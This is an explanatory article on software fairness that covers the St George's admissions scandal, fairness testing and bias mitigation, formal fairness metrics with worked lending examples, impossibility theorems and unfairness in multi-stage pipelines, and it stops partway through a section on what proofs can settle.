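# Software Fairness: Definitions, AI Systems and the EU AI Act

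## What software fairness means and where the field began

Software fairness means that a software system does not treat people worse because of a characteristic such as sex, race or age. The term also refers to the branch of software engineering research that studies how to specify fairness, test for it and repair systems that lack it. Most of that research dates from after 2017 and concerns programs that learn their behaviour from data. Unfair software is older than that, and one well-documented early case involved no machine learning.

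### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program for the initial screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of about 2,500 applicants a year on their written applications alone, while about 70 per cent of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote rules that imitated them. He wanted to save time and hoped that applying the same rules to every applicant would make selection more consistent. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors and found that its decisions matched theirs 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

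The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reported that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

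In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. In 1988 the commission published its finding that the school had discriminated on grounds of race and sex. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected. Colleagues ostracised Collier for reporting the program and told him that he had forfeited any chance of a professorship, as he recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020).

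Some staff had reviewed the program and noticed the rules on name and birthplace, but they did not act sooner because Franglen assured them that the effect was marginal. Many others did not know what the program contained. The school's overall figures also looked good, since 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains how the school could have these figures even though its program was biased. Of the non-Caucasian students, 37 per cent had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasians. Applicants whom the program had marked down got the grades and entered by this other route, so the overall figures hid the program's bias.

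The program passed its acceptance test, which was agreement with the selection panel. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it was "merely reflecting" a bias the panel already had. The fault was in the requirement, and implementing the same requirement more carefully would have reproduced the discrimination more exactly.

### Three definitions

*Software Fairness* (Brun and Meliou, 2018) treats cases of this kind as software defects. It compares fairness with quality and security, which engineers call non-functional properties because they concern how well a system does its job rather than what that job is. Engineers learned from security that they cannot add such a property once the system is finished. Brun and Meliou expect the same of fairness and set out four tasks: specifying it in the requirements, designing for it, checking it, and maintaining it as the software changes.

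A 2022 survey by Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues is also called *Software Fairness*, and its journal version appeared in October 2025. It defines software fairness as a property of "learning-based systems" that keeps the software from exhibiting bias. Taken literally, this definition excludes St George's, where a person wrote the rules. *Software Fairness Debt*, by De Souza Santos, Fronchetti and colleagues (2024), defines it more broadly, as an ethical principle and the practice of ensuring that systems and their outcomes are just across groups of people, whatever their race, gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status.

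The wider reading fits the known causes of discrimination better, because they can occur in software without a trained model. Brun and Meliou trace discrimination to biased data, vague requirements, poor design, coding errors and unintended interactions between components.

All three definitions are open to an objection from outside engineering. *Fairness Across Fields*, a 2026 comparison of software engineering with the human sciences, finds that engineers usually turn fairness into something they can compute, measure and verify, and so come to see it as a technical attribute of data or models. The St George's case partly supports this objection. Much of the commission's criticism concerned staff who never asked what the program contained and others who knew but did not report it, and no property of the code would have corrected their conduct.

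### Basic terms

A *protected attribute* (some papers write "sensitive attribute") is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on the basis of which unequal treatment is suspect. A *proxy* is an unprotected input that correlates with a protected attribute. St George's used surname and birthplace as proxies by design, but proxies more often get in by accident. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which areas of the United States would get free same-day delivery. Race was not an input, yet the software left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every neighbourhood around them was included. After protests from politicians and residents in three states, Amazon reversed course within days. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses the case to show that other inputs can carry information about race.

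Deleting the protected attribute is therefore a weak remedy, and it can also make the system harder to check. In 1988 the commission recommended that the national application form start asking about racial origin, because without that information nobody could compare the acceptance rates of different groups. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minorities should have to identify themselves to be protected.

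A *classifier* is a program that sorts each case into one of a few categories, such as "grant the loan" or "refuse it". In machine learning, developers supply *training data*, a set of past cases with their outcomes, instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. A learning procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit those cases.

Two families of definitions describe fair treatment by such a program. *Group fairness* requires that a chosen statistic be equal across groups. For example, the bank approves the same fraction of applicants of each race. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. Galhotra and colleagues use a strict version, which requires the same decision for two applicants who differ only in race. They define *causal discrimination* as the share of inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes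 the output.

Software can produce equal outcomes across groups and still treat individuals differently because of their race. Galhotra and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that lends to a random 30 per cent of applicants from one race and to the richest 30 per cent from another. The approval rates match, so the bank passes the group test, even though it applies different rules to the two races. Conversely, a bank that lends to everyone above a certain income and to nobody below it always gives the same answer to two applicants who differ only in race, but its approval rates will differ between races where income correlates with race. Formal work on fairness definitions starts from conflicts like these.

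A *fairness bug* is a flaw that makes a system's behaviour depart from a stated fairness condition. *Fairness testing* means running the system on chosen inputs to find these bugs. Every software test needs a *test oracle*, a rule for deciding whether an output is a failure. A calculator's oracle is simple, since any answer to 2 + 3 other than 5 is wrong, but nobody can tell that a loan decision is unfair by looking at that one output. In their survey *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) name this as a main difficulty of the field, because the tester has to consider inputs and outputs from several demographic groups together.

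Galhotra and colleagues test individual fairness by running a program on an input, changing only the race, running it again and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, the program fails, and the tester does not need to know whether the applicant deserved the loan. At St George's, submitting the same form once with an English surname and once with a Pakistani one could have quickly exposed the 15-point penalty. But Amazon's delivery software would have passed this test for race because it had no race field to change. To find that fault, a tester has to compare outcomes across real neighbourhoods.

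Comparing outputs is one step in a longer process. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) describes how testers decide on the fairness conditions and the test oracle, sample or generate inputs, run the tests, judge whether they were adequate, write bug reports and repair the software.

*Bias mitigation* is the repair step for a trained model: an attempt to reduce a measured disparity. It can act at three points.

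- Before training (*pre-processing*), developers change the data. They may give some records more weight or alter some of the recorded outcomes.
- During training (*in-processing*), they change the learning itself. In one design covered in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), a second model tries to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and the pair together score better on fairness measures than the first model alone.
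- After training (*post-processing*), they leave the model as it is and adjust its outputs, for instance by moving the score above which an applicant succeeds.

A team's choice among these methods depends on what it can access, as *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains. Pre-processing requires the training data, in-processing requires control over training, and most post-processing requires neither. A company that buys a finished model from a supplier may be able to use only post-processing.

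### How it differs from algorithmic fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study, mainly within machine learning, of fair decision rules and models. It shares most of its definitions with software fairness, and many papers could belong to either field. The two fields differ in emphasis, and this affects which faults a researcher is likely to find.

Research on algorithmic fairness usually studies a model that takes in data and produces a prediction. Software engineers look at the whole system around the model, including databases, forms and ordinary code. Brun and Meliou give the example of E-Verify, a US government service that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. It rejected naturalised citizens 30 times as often as people born citizens, and legal temporary residents 50 times as often. The cause was database errors, which were more common in Department of Homeland Security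 records than in Social Security Administration records. An audit of the decision rule alone could have missed the problem.

Software fairness also has a wider scope than work on algorithms, which concentrates on training and prediction. It begins earlier, when someone has to ask the client which kind of fairness the system should have, and continues after release. Brun and Meliou use the term "discrimination regressions" for changes to code or data that introduce discrimination into a system. Engineers already rerun old tests after each update to catch ordinary regressions, and *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) cites recent work that extends this practice, together with continuous monitoring, to fairness.

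Machine learning researchers and software engineers also use different vocabularies for fairness. Researchers speak of metrics and constraints. They measure a gap in approval rates, for instance, and train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping the gap small. Engineers speak of requirements, oracles, bugs and debt. To them, a gap of ten percentage points is a bug only if it breaks a written requirement. The practical advantage of this approach is that a bug can be reported and assigned to someone to fix. Its weakness is that, in Chen and colleagues' definition, the requirement depends on whichever notion of fairness the developers have adopted, so a team with a weak notion, or none, will find few bugs or none. The St George's program, for example, had almost no defects when measured against its own stated requirement.

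*Fairness debt* takes a familiar metaphor from software management and stretches it. Technical debt is the later cost of a shortcut: a team skips some design work to meet a deadline and pays "interest" afterwards in harder maintenance. Social debt is the similar cost of bad decisions about how a team organises itself. De Souza Santos and colleagues reviewed 39 software engineering papers and concluded that neither idea covers what happens when a team ships a system without adequate fairness checks. They define fairness debt as design, implementation or managerial choices that bring short-term benefits but make later changes costly or unfeasible, with effects on society as well as on the system. They trace it to eight kinds of bias:

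- in developers' own thinking (cognitive bias) and in the surrounding society
- in historical records and in training data
- in requirements, design, models and testing.

Technical debt slows down the team that took it on, whereas fairness debt largely harms people outside the company, such as a rejected job applicant who never learns why. The metaphor therefore describes the harm well but is a poorer guide to behaviour, since managers repay technical debt partly because it disrupts their own schedules. Fairness debt does have some effect on them too. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, describe a growing backlog in projects that put fairness off, which a team may later have to clear by redesigning user flows, retraining models or overhauling its data governance.

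### How the field formed

Chen and colleagues trace work on fairness back to the late 1960s, when psychometricians began to examine whether educational tests were fair. They date interest in fairness among both machine learning and software engineering researchers to around 2008.

An engineering paper from that year shows how differently the subject began. In *"Fairness Analysis" in Requirements Assignments*, Finkelstein, Harman and colleagues (2008) studied fairness to customers. Motorola had to choose which of 35 candidate requirements for its handheld devices to include in the next release, and its four customers, all mobile telephone operators, wanted different things. A fair choice might satisfy the same number of requests from each operator, deliver the same value to each as that operator judged it, or spend the same amount on each. Finkelstein and colleagues treated these as separate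 goals and used an evolutionary search to find the selections that no other selection could beat on every goal at once. In the Motorola data, the selections that satisfied more requirements on average also distributed them less evenly. The study did not involve protected groups, but Finkelstein and colleagues already held that fairness has several equally valid formulations that may conflict, and that an engineer can show the trade-offs to whoever has to decide.

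In concurrency and scheduling, fairness has another meaning, unrelated to discrimination. A system is fair if every process that keeps waiting for a resource eventually gets it.

Research on discrimination as a software defect took shape in 2017. Nepomuceno and Petrillo date the first studies that use the term "software fairness", or address the subject directly, to about that year. In September, Galhotra and colleagues presented the first fairness testing paper at a software engineering conference in Paderborn. Their tool, Themis, automatically generates tests from a description of a program's valid inputs and estimates how much the program discriminates. They tried it on 20 decision-making programs, 12 of which came from earlier work that aimed to avoid discrimination. Brun and Meliou mention two other early efforts: FairTest, which runs statistical analyses on tests that developers write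 by hand, and FairSquare, which tries to prove fairness properties of a program mathematically.

The first workshop followed on 29 May 2018 in Gothenburg, alongside the International Conference on Software Engineering. In *Message from the FairWare 2018 Chairs*, its organisers, Brun, Meliou and Johnson (2018), presented it as the system-building side of a problem that machine learning researchers and theorists had already begun to study. The proceedings, *FairWare '18* (2018), show that the field's scope was not yet settled. One paper sorted through more than twenty competing definitions of fairness, another reported on a draft industry standard for algorithmic bias, and others dealt with electronic financial markets and self-driving cars. That November, Brun and Meliou published their call to action. They had noticed that many machine learning, policy and legal experts but few software engineers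 attended the new academic conference on fairness and accountability that year.

### What changes when software learns

According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught because it had written its bias into the program. An investigator could read the rule and see how it counted against each applicant.

A trained classifier contains no such line of code. If Franglen had trained one on the panel's past gradings, it could well have learned much the same penalty. But the penalty would have been spread across a large set of numbers that no one had chosen individually, so no one could have found it by reading the code.

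This deprives engineers of some of their easiest checks. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, a 2025 position paper, discusses MBFair, a method that checks a software design for individual fairness while the design still consists of diagrams. But MBFair handles only decision software built from if-then-else rules, not machine learning. To check learned behaviour, engineers mainly run the finished system and study how its outputs vary with its inputs, so they discover faults late. Repairs are also less direct. A programmer could have deleted the surname rule from Franglen's program, but the developer of a trained model has to alter the data, the training or the outputs and then test again.

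Passing a test is also weaker evidence of fairness than of ordinary correctness. One wrong answer proves that a calculator is faulty, and one pair of applicants can prove a breach of individual fairness, but it takes many decisions to show that approval rates are unequal. Brun and Meliou note that many fairness properties are aggregates over many runs and depend on the people who use the system as well as on the software. A loan model can meet a group fairness requirement in one city and violate it in another where incomes are distributed differently. It can also begin to violate the requirement in the first city, with no change to the code, when different people start to apply.

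Individual unfairness can be harder to test for when software handles language or images. Soremekun and colleagues give the example of a program that judges the emotion in a text and gives a different verdict when "man" becomes "woman". Swapping one word is simple, but producing two photographs that are identical except for the person's race is much harder, and Brun and Meliou listed test inputs of this kind among the major open challenges in 2018. Comparing the outputs can be just as hard. Galhotra and colleagues wrote their definitions for yes-or-no decisions and noted that richer outputs, such as a ranked list of hotels, need a measure of how far apart two answers are. Someone who knows the domain has to supply that measure and decide how large a difference counts as discrimination.

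## Formal definitions and what can be proved about them

Researchers have proposed many formal conditions that a fair program should meet. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, collected the twenty most prominent ones for classifiers and tested one credit-scoring model against most of them. The model passed some and failed others. The definitions disagree partly for mathematical reasons, which no improvement to the model would remove.

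### Comparing groups

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group, A or B. Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 otherwise. Ŷ is the program's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval for an applicant from group A.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a lender. In group A 50 of them would repay, and in group B 20 would, so the groups have *base rates* of 0.5 and 0.2. In both groups, the lender's classifier approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay (a *true-positive rate* of 0.8) and 20 per cent of the people who would not (a *false-positive rate* of 0.2). The lender therefore approves 50 applicants from A (40 who would repay and 10 who would not) and 32 from B (16 who would repay and 16 who would not).

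*Statistical parity difference* is the gap between the approval rates:

SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)|

For this lender, the difference in approval rates is |0.50 − 0.32| = 0.18. The measure does not depend on who would repay, so the lender could bring it to zero by approving any 18 more people from group B.

*Equal opportunity difference* compares only the people who would repay, and is the gap between their chances of approval:

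EOD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)|

Here it is |0.8 − 0.8| = 0.

*Average odds difference* also counts the people who would not repay. It averages the gap in true-positive rates (TPR) and the gap in false-positive rates (FPR):

AOD = ½ × (|TPR in A − TPR in B| + |FPR in A − FPR in B|)

This is zero as well. The formulas above follow *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses absolute values, as is common in software engineering. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced IBM's widely used toolkit of the same name, defines average odds difference as the plain mean of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, so the two can cancel. If the true-positive rate is 0.1 lower in group B and the false-positive rate is 0.1 higher, the plain mean is 0 and the absolute version is 0.1. A classifier that is worse at judging group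 B can therefore get a perfect score on the older definition.

The abbreviations can also mislead, because two papers can report different measures under the name "EOD" for the same model. Li and colleagues use EOD for equal opportunity difference, while *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for *equalized odds*, the stricter condition that both the true-positive and the false-positive rates match.

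*Predictive parity* starts from the decision and looks at what happens afterwards. Among the people the lender approves, the same share should repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This share is the classifier's *precision*. In group A, 40 of the 50 approved applicants will repay, a precision of 0.8, compared with 16 of 32, or 0.5, in group B. A loan officer who knows these figures therefore has a reason to trust an approval less when the applicant comes from B.

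The lender's classifier is thus perfectly fair by two of these measures and clearly unfair by the other two.

### Comparing individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned individual fairness into a condition on pairs of people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much two people, x and y, differ for the task at hand. M(x) is the set of probabilities of each possible outcome for x, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

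A lender that treats everyone identically always satisfies the condition, even if its decisions are useless. A lender with a sharp income threshold usually violates it, because an applicant just above the threshold is certain to be approved and a nearly identical applicant just below it is certain to be rejected. To comply, the lender would have to let the chance of approval rise gradually with income, which means deciding at random for applicants near the threshold.

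The definition depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are, and *Fairness Through Awareness* assumes that somebody can supply it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) finds the principle appealing but asks what it means for two people to be similar, and points to a proposal to let a human arbiter decide. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call the need for this measure the main practical barrier to using the definition. Verma and Rubin saw how much the choice matters when they defined distance as the age difference between two applicants divided by 56 years, the largest difference in their data. They compared each applicant with copies that differed only in age. No applicant's result broke the condition at a difference of 5 years, but 6.7 per cent of results did at 25 years.

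The causal discrimination score of Galhotra, Brun and Meliou avoids most of this difficulty. Stated exactly, it is:

the share of inputs k for which some input k′ differs from k only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that individual fairness generalises this idea. The two agree if the distance is 0 between people who differ only in the protected attribute and 1 between all others. A tester using this distance therefore doesn't need an expert to set it.

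Using a proxy does not affect this score, as Amazon's delivery software showed, and the resulting gap between groups can be large. Suppose a lender looks only at postcodes, and approves everyone who lives in the north of a city and refuses everyone in the south. Its causal discrimination score is zero. If 90 of the 100 applicants from A live in the north, and 20 of the 100 from B, the lender approves 90 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, a gap of 0.70.

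This example is compatible with a theorem that appears to rule it out. Galhotra and colleagues proved that a program's group discrimination score, the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates, can never exceed its causal discrimination score. The theorem concerns the set of all possible inputs, where every applicant from A has a counterpart in B with the same postcode, income and savings. A program that ignores the group gives both the same answer, so the approval rates must match. Real applicants are not matched in this way. Galhotra and colleagues use the term "apparent discrimination" for scores computed on part of the input space, such as a bank's actual customers, and note that correlations between inputs can produce a gap there. A tester who generates every combination of inputs equally often will therefore find no discrimination by the postcode lender on either score.

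The two scores can also differ in the other direction, as they did for the bank that applied different rules to two races. The difference is as large as possible if a lender approves only northerners from A and southerners from B, and each group is split evenly between north and south. Both groups then have a 50 per cent approval rate, but changing any applicant's group reverses the decision.

Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding an attribute to the set under test can never lower either score, so a program that discriminates by race also discriminates by race and sex together. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a program approves every woman of race A, every man of race B, and nobody else. If the four subgroups are equal in size, it approves half of each race and half of each sex. An audit that compares approval rates by race, and then by sex, will miss the discrimination between subgroups.

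*Counterfactual fairness* tries to deal with proxies such as postcode directly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a decision be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, G = a)

Ŷ(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′, and X is everything else the lender recorded. The equality has to hold for every record, decision and pair of groups.

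Checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, a set of equations stating which attributes influence which others. The analyst takes one applicant's record and infers the background factors that group membership does not affect. Keeping those fixed, the analyst changes the group and recomputes everything that depends on it, which may include where the applicant would have lived. The analyst then runs the classifier on the altered record and compares the result with the original. A causal discrimination test changes the group but keeps the postcode fixed, whereas here the postcode may change too. A lender that decides by postcode therefore fails if the model includes an influence of group on residence.

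That proviso is the weak point, because an analyst who leaves the influence out of the model will clear the same lender. Kusner and colleagues argue that criteria based only on probabilities cannot show how unfairness arises, and the postcode case supports their argument. But the test can be no more reliable than the causal model, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that ideas of fairness can mislead when they conflict with the real causal relationships.

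### Sixteen tests of one credit model

Verma and Rubin trained a standard classifier on the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants and records whether each had good or bad credit. They asked whether it treated men and women differently. As the data contain no single women, they compared married and divorced applicants. Some of their results were:

| Measure | Men | Women | Judgement |
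|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated good | 0.81 | 0.75 | fail |
| Share rated good, among applicants with similar loan size, credit history, employment and age | 0.46 | 0.49 | pass |
| Precision of a good rating | 0.73 | 0.74 | pass |
| True-positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 | pass |
| False-positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | fail |
| Overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.71 | pass |

Verma and Rubin tested a model against sixteen of the twenty definitions. It satisfied six, failed eight and partly satisfied two. The other four definitions depend on causal models, and Verma and Rubin could only illustrate them with a small diagram they drew themselves.

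The judgements depend on the tolerance chosen as well as on the definitions. Verma and Rubin treated a difference of 0.03 as minor and a difference of 0.06 as a failure. That may be sensible, but none of the listed definitions includes a cut-off. With a tolerance of 0.02, two of the passes in the table would become failures.

They also ran a causal discrimination test, comparing each applicant with a copy that differed only in gender. The rating changed for 8.8 per cent of applicants. When they retrained the model without gender, it changed for none. But a model with no gender input always passes this test, as the postcode lender does, even if its other inputs reveal gender. The result therefore does not support their conclusion that no other attribute was acting as a proxy for gender.

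### Why the group measures conflict

The lender in the example could try to repair its precision gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that shows why this will cost it something else. Write p for a group's base rate. The share of the group that the lender approves and that repays is p × TPR, and the share that it approves and that defaults is (1 − p) × FPR. Precision depends only on the ratio of these two quantities. Rearranged, this gives:

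FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as it should be. If two groups have the same precision and true-positive rate, everything on the right is the same except p. So if their base rates differ, their false-positive rates must differ too. The equation holds for any yes-or-no classifier that approves some people who repay, however it was built.

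Chouldechova lists three ways to tune a classifier under this constraint: letting precision, false-positive rates or true-positive rates differ between groups. The table applies each to the lender and adds a fourth case that equalises both approvals and precision. Where a column has two figures, the first is for group A.

| What the lender lets differ | Approved (would repay + would not) in A | Approved in B | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
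|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40 + 10 | 16 + 16 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| False-positive rate | 40 + 10 | 16 + 4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.05 |
| True-positive rate | 10 + 10 | 16 + 16 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Both error rates | 16 + 4 | 16 + 4 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.32, 0.8 | 0.08, 0.05 |

Some of these options are worse than they look. When only the true-positive rates differ, the lender approves a fifth of the repayers and a fifth of the defaulters in group A, so its decisions there are no better than random. When only the false-positive rates differ, the lender must be much better at spotting defaulters in group B than it was before, and its data may not allow that. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the theorem rules out only the combination of predictive parity with equality in both error rates. The table shows that predictive parity can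 still hold together with equal opportunity, or with statistical parity.

Statistical parity conflicts with equal error rates for a separate reason. When both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the approval gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In this example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The gap is zero only if the base rates match or the classifier approves defaulters as often as repayers. It grows as the classifier improves, and a perfect classifier would approve 50 people from A and 20 from B.

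Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about scores, such as an estimated 70 per cent chance of repayment. They set three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70 per cent do repay, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: the people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
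- *Balance for the negative class*: the people who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. The lender's example illustrates the core of the proof. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it who repay. In group A this means 50x + 50y = 50, and in group B it means 80x + 20y = 20. Dividing the equations by 50 and 20 gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, so x must be 0 and y must be 1. Every defaulter then has a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1, so the scores predict perfectly. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, such as giving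 every applicant the same score.

The theorem needs few assumptions. It allows randomised scores, covers yes-or-no classifiers as a special case, and does not depend on how the data came about. It holds even if the scorer knows the true probability of repayment for every kind of applicant, so a real lender, who has to estimate those probabilities, can only do worse. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores which nearly satisfy all three still require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They stress that the result applies equally to human judges, and they do not recommend which condition to give up.

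Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, and with equal precision and true-positive rates for both groups, her equation gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Both sides' figures could therefore be correct, and they disagreed about which measure a fair tool should equalise.

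### Fair parts and unfair wholes

The definitions so far concern one decision taken once, but most software combines several decisions. Suppose an applicant has to pass two automatic checks, one on identity and one on credit, and each check passes half of group A and half of group B. Statistical parity difference is then zero for each check. In group A, the same people pass both checks, perhaps because both use the same records. In group B, the results of the two checks are independent. As a result, 50 per cent of A pass both checks but only 25 per cent of B do. If everyone in B who passed one check failed the other, nobody from B would pass both.

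Neither check contains the fault. It lies in how their results overlap, which the pass rates of the separate checks do not reveal.

Dwork and Ilvento studied this problem, mainly for individual fairness, and found it in several kinds of system. In one kind, a person needs only one success out of several attempts. Suppose two students' qualifications give them a 50 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of admission at any college, and this difference of 0.49 is the largest that fairness permits. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 75 per cent and about 2 per cent. The difference has grown to 0.73, though each college was fair. It shrinks again with enough applications, because both students become almost certain to get an offer, but Dwork and Ilvento expect real students to apply to only perhaps five or ten colleges.

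Two decisions can each be fair by their own standard and still leave equally qualified people with unequal chances when a person needs both to succeed. For example, a university admits ten equally qualified students, two of whom can pay the fees themselves. The aid office has limited money, so it gives all ten the same chance of a full award. Both offices have been fair by their own standards, but the two students who can pay can attend whatever happens, while the other eight can attend only if they receive an award.

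Competition between decisions has a similar effect. On a web page with room for one advertisement, an employer bids for two equally qualified people with the same probability, 0.8. A seller of household goods, who outbids the employer whenever both bid, bids for one person with probability 0.75 and for the other with probability 0.25. The two people therefore see the job advertisement with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with realistic similarity measures, some pair of individually fair advertisers will produce unfair results of this kind, whatever rule settles ties. Their remedy is to choose an advertiser by lottery before asking whether it wants to bid, but the page then shows fewer advertisements.

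An employer that tries to correct the imbalance alone can end up hiding it. Suppose the seller bids most aggressively for new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and raises its bids for women. It wins back women without small children, and the overall figures for men and women become equal, but new mothers still do not see the advertisement. The employer may not even be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

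*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) identifies conditions under which fairness at each stage of a decision process makes the whole process fair. In its model, an employer first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. Equal opportunity at both stages guarantees equal opportunity overall if the employer measures both against fitness for the job, and measures the hiring stage among the people it interviewed. Disparities between groups multiply across the stages, so they can also cancel out. If an employer interviews qualified minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, then hires them from the interview pool at a third of the majority's rate, qualified applicants from both groups have the same overall chance of being hired. In practice the guarantee often fails because employers choose whom to interview from résumés, and a good candidate who never had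 advice on writing one can be rejected before anyone assesses their skill.

This suggests that a better way to test the lender's two checks is to run the credit check only on applicants who have passed the identity check. The credit check passes half of each group when run on all applicants, but when run on those who passed the identity check, it passes everyone from A and half of those from B. This test reveals the problem, but the tester needs both checks to run it.

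Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) also show, in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, that unfairness can be arbitrarily large in a pipeline with only two stages, and that designers can ensure fairness only if the design of one stage depends in some way on the design of the other. These results limit what separate teams can do. The paper's constructions still allow changes to later stages, so a company need not fix the entire pipeline at the start.

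These proofs are the clearest argument for treating fairness as a property of systems, because they show that fair models can combine into an unfair system. A company therefore cannot certify each model and stop there. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of components alone cannot safely show whether the whole system is fair or unfair, since components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system. Software engineers run integration tests for a similar reason, because parts that work separately can fail together. The theorems establish that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Dwork and Ilvento point to observational studies on that question, including one in which a job advertisement meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers were competing for the same people.

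### Whether a formula can capture fairness

Many critics think formal definitions are the wrong place to start. Narayanan (2018), in *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, argues that the definitions carry values and politics, and that apparently technical debates about them are debates about what is right. Chouldechova herself writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In a discrimination case, a court considers, among other things, whether the employer had a good reason for a practice that disadvantages one group, and none of the formulas above accounts for such reasons.

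*Conditional statistical parity*, the second line of the German credit table, compares approval rates only among applicants who are alike in certain legitimate respects. Verma and Rubin chose loan size, credit history, employment and age, and the model passed. Someone who thinks that women's employment histories reflect past discrimination would leave employment out, and might get a different result. The formula doesn't determine which factors are legitimate, so people have to choose them. They also have to choose the distance in individual fairness, the arrows in a causal model, and the subgroups and thresholds, which an organisation has to settle for every new application, according to *Fairness definitions explained and illustrated with examples*. Leaving these choices to experts doesn't remove the problem, because experts have their own biases, as Verma and Rubin note.

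The engineering reply is that without a stated condition, a test has no oracle, meaning no way to decide whether a result is correct. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* adds that writing an intuitive notion down formally reveals the assumptions behind it, so even readers who reject the second line of the German credit table can use it to see which four factors to argue about.

The reply justifies using formulas as test conditions, but it does not show that a program which meets its condition is fair. The objection still applies to anyone who takes a zero on one of these measures to mean that a program is fair. Refusing to use formulas does not remove the conflicts between them. The decisions of a loan officer who has never heard of predictive parity still produce approval rates, error rates and a repayment rate, which must satisfy the same equation as a classifier's.

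### What proof can and cannot settle

Proof is most useful at the start of a project. Suppose a client asks for equal precision and equal error rates in two groups whose base rates differ. Before anyone collects data or trains a model, an engineer can explain that only a perfect classifier could meet this requirement, and can show how each way of relaxing it would affect applicants.

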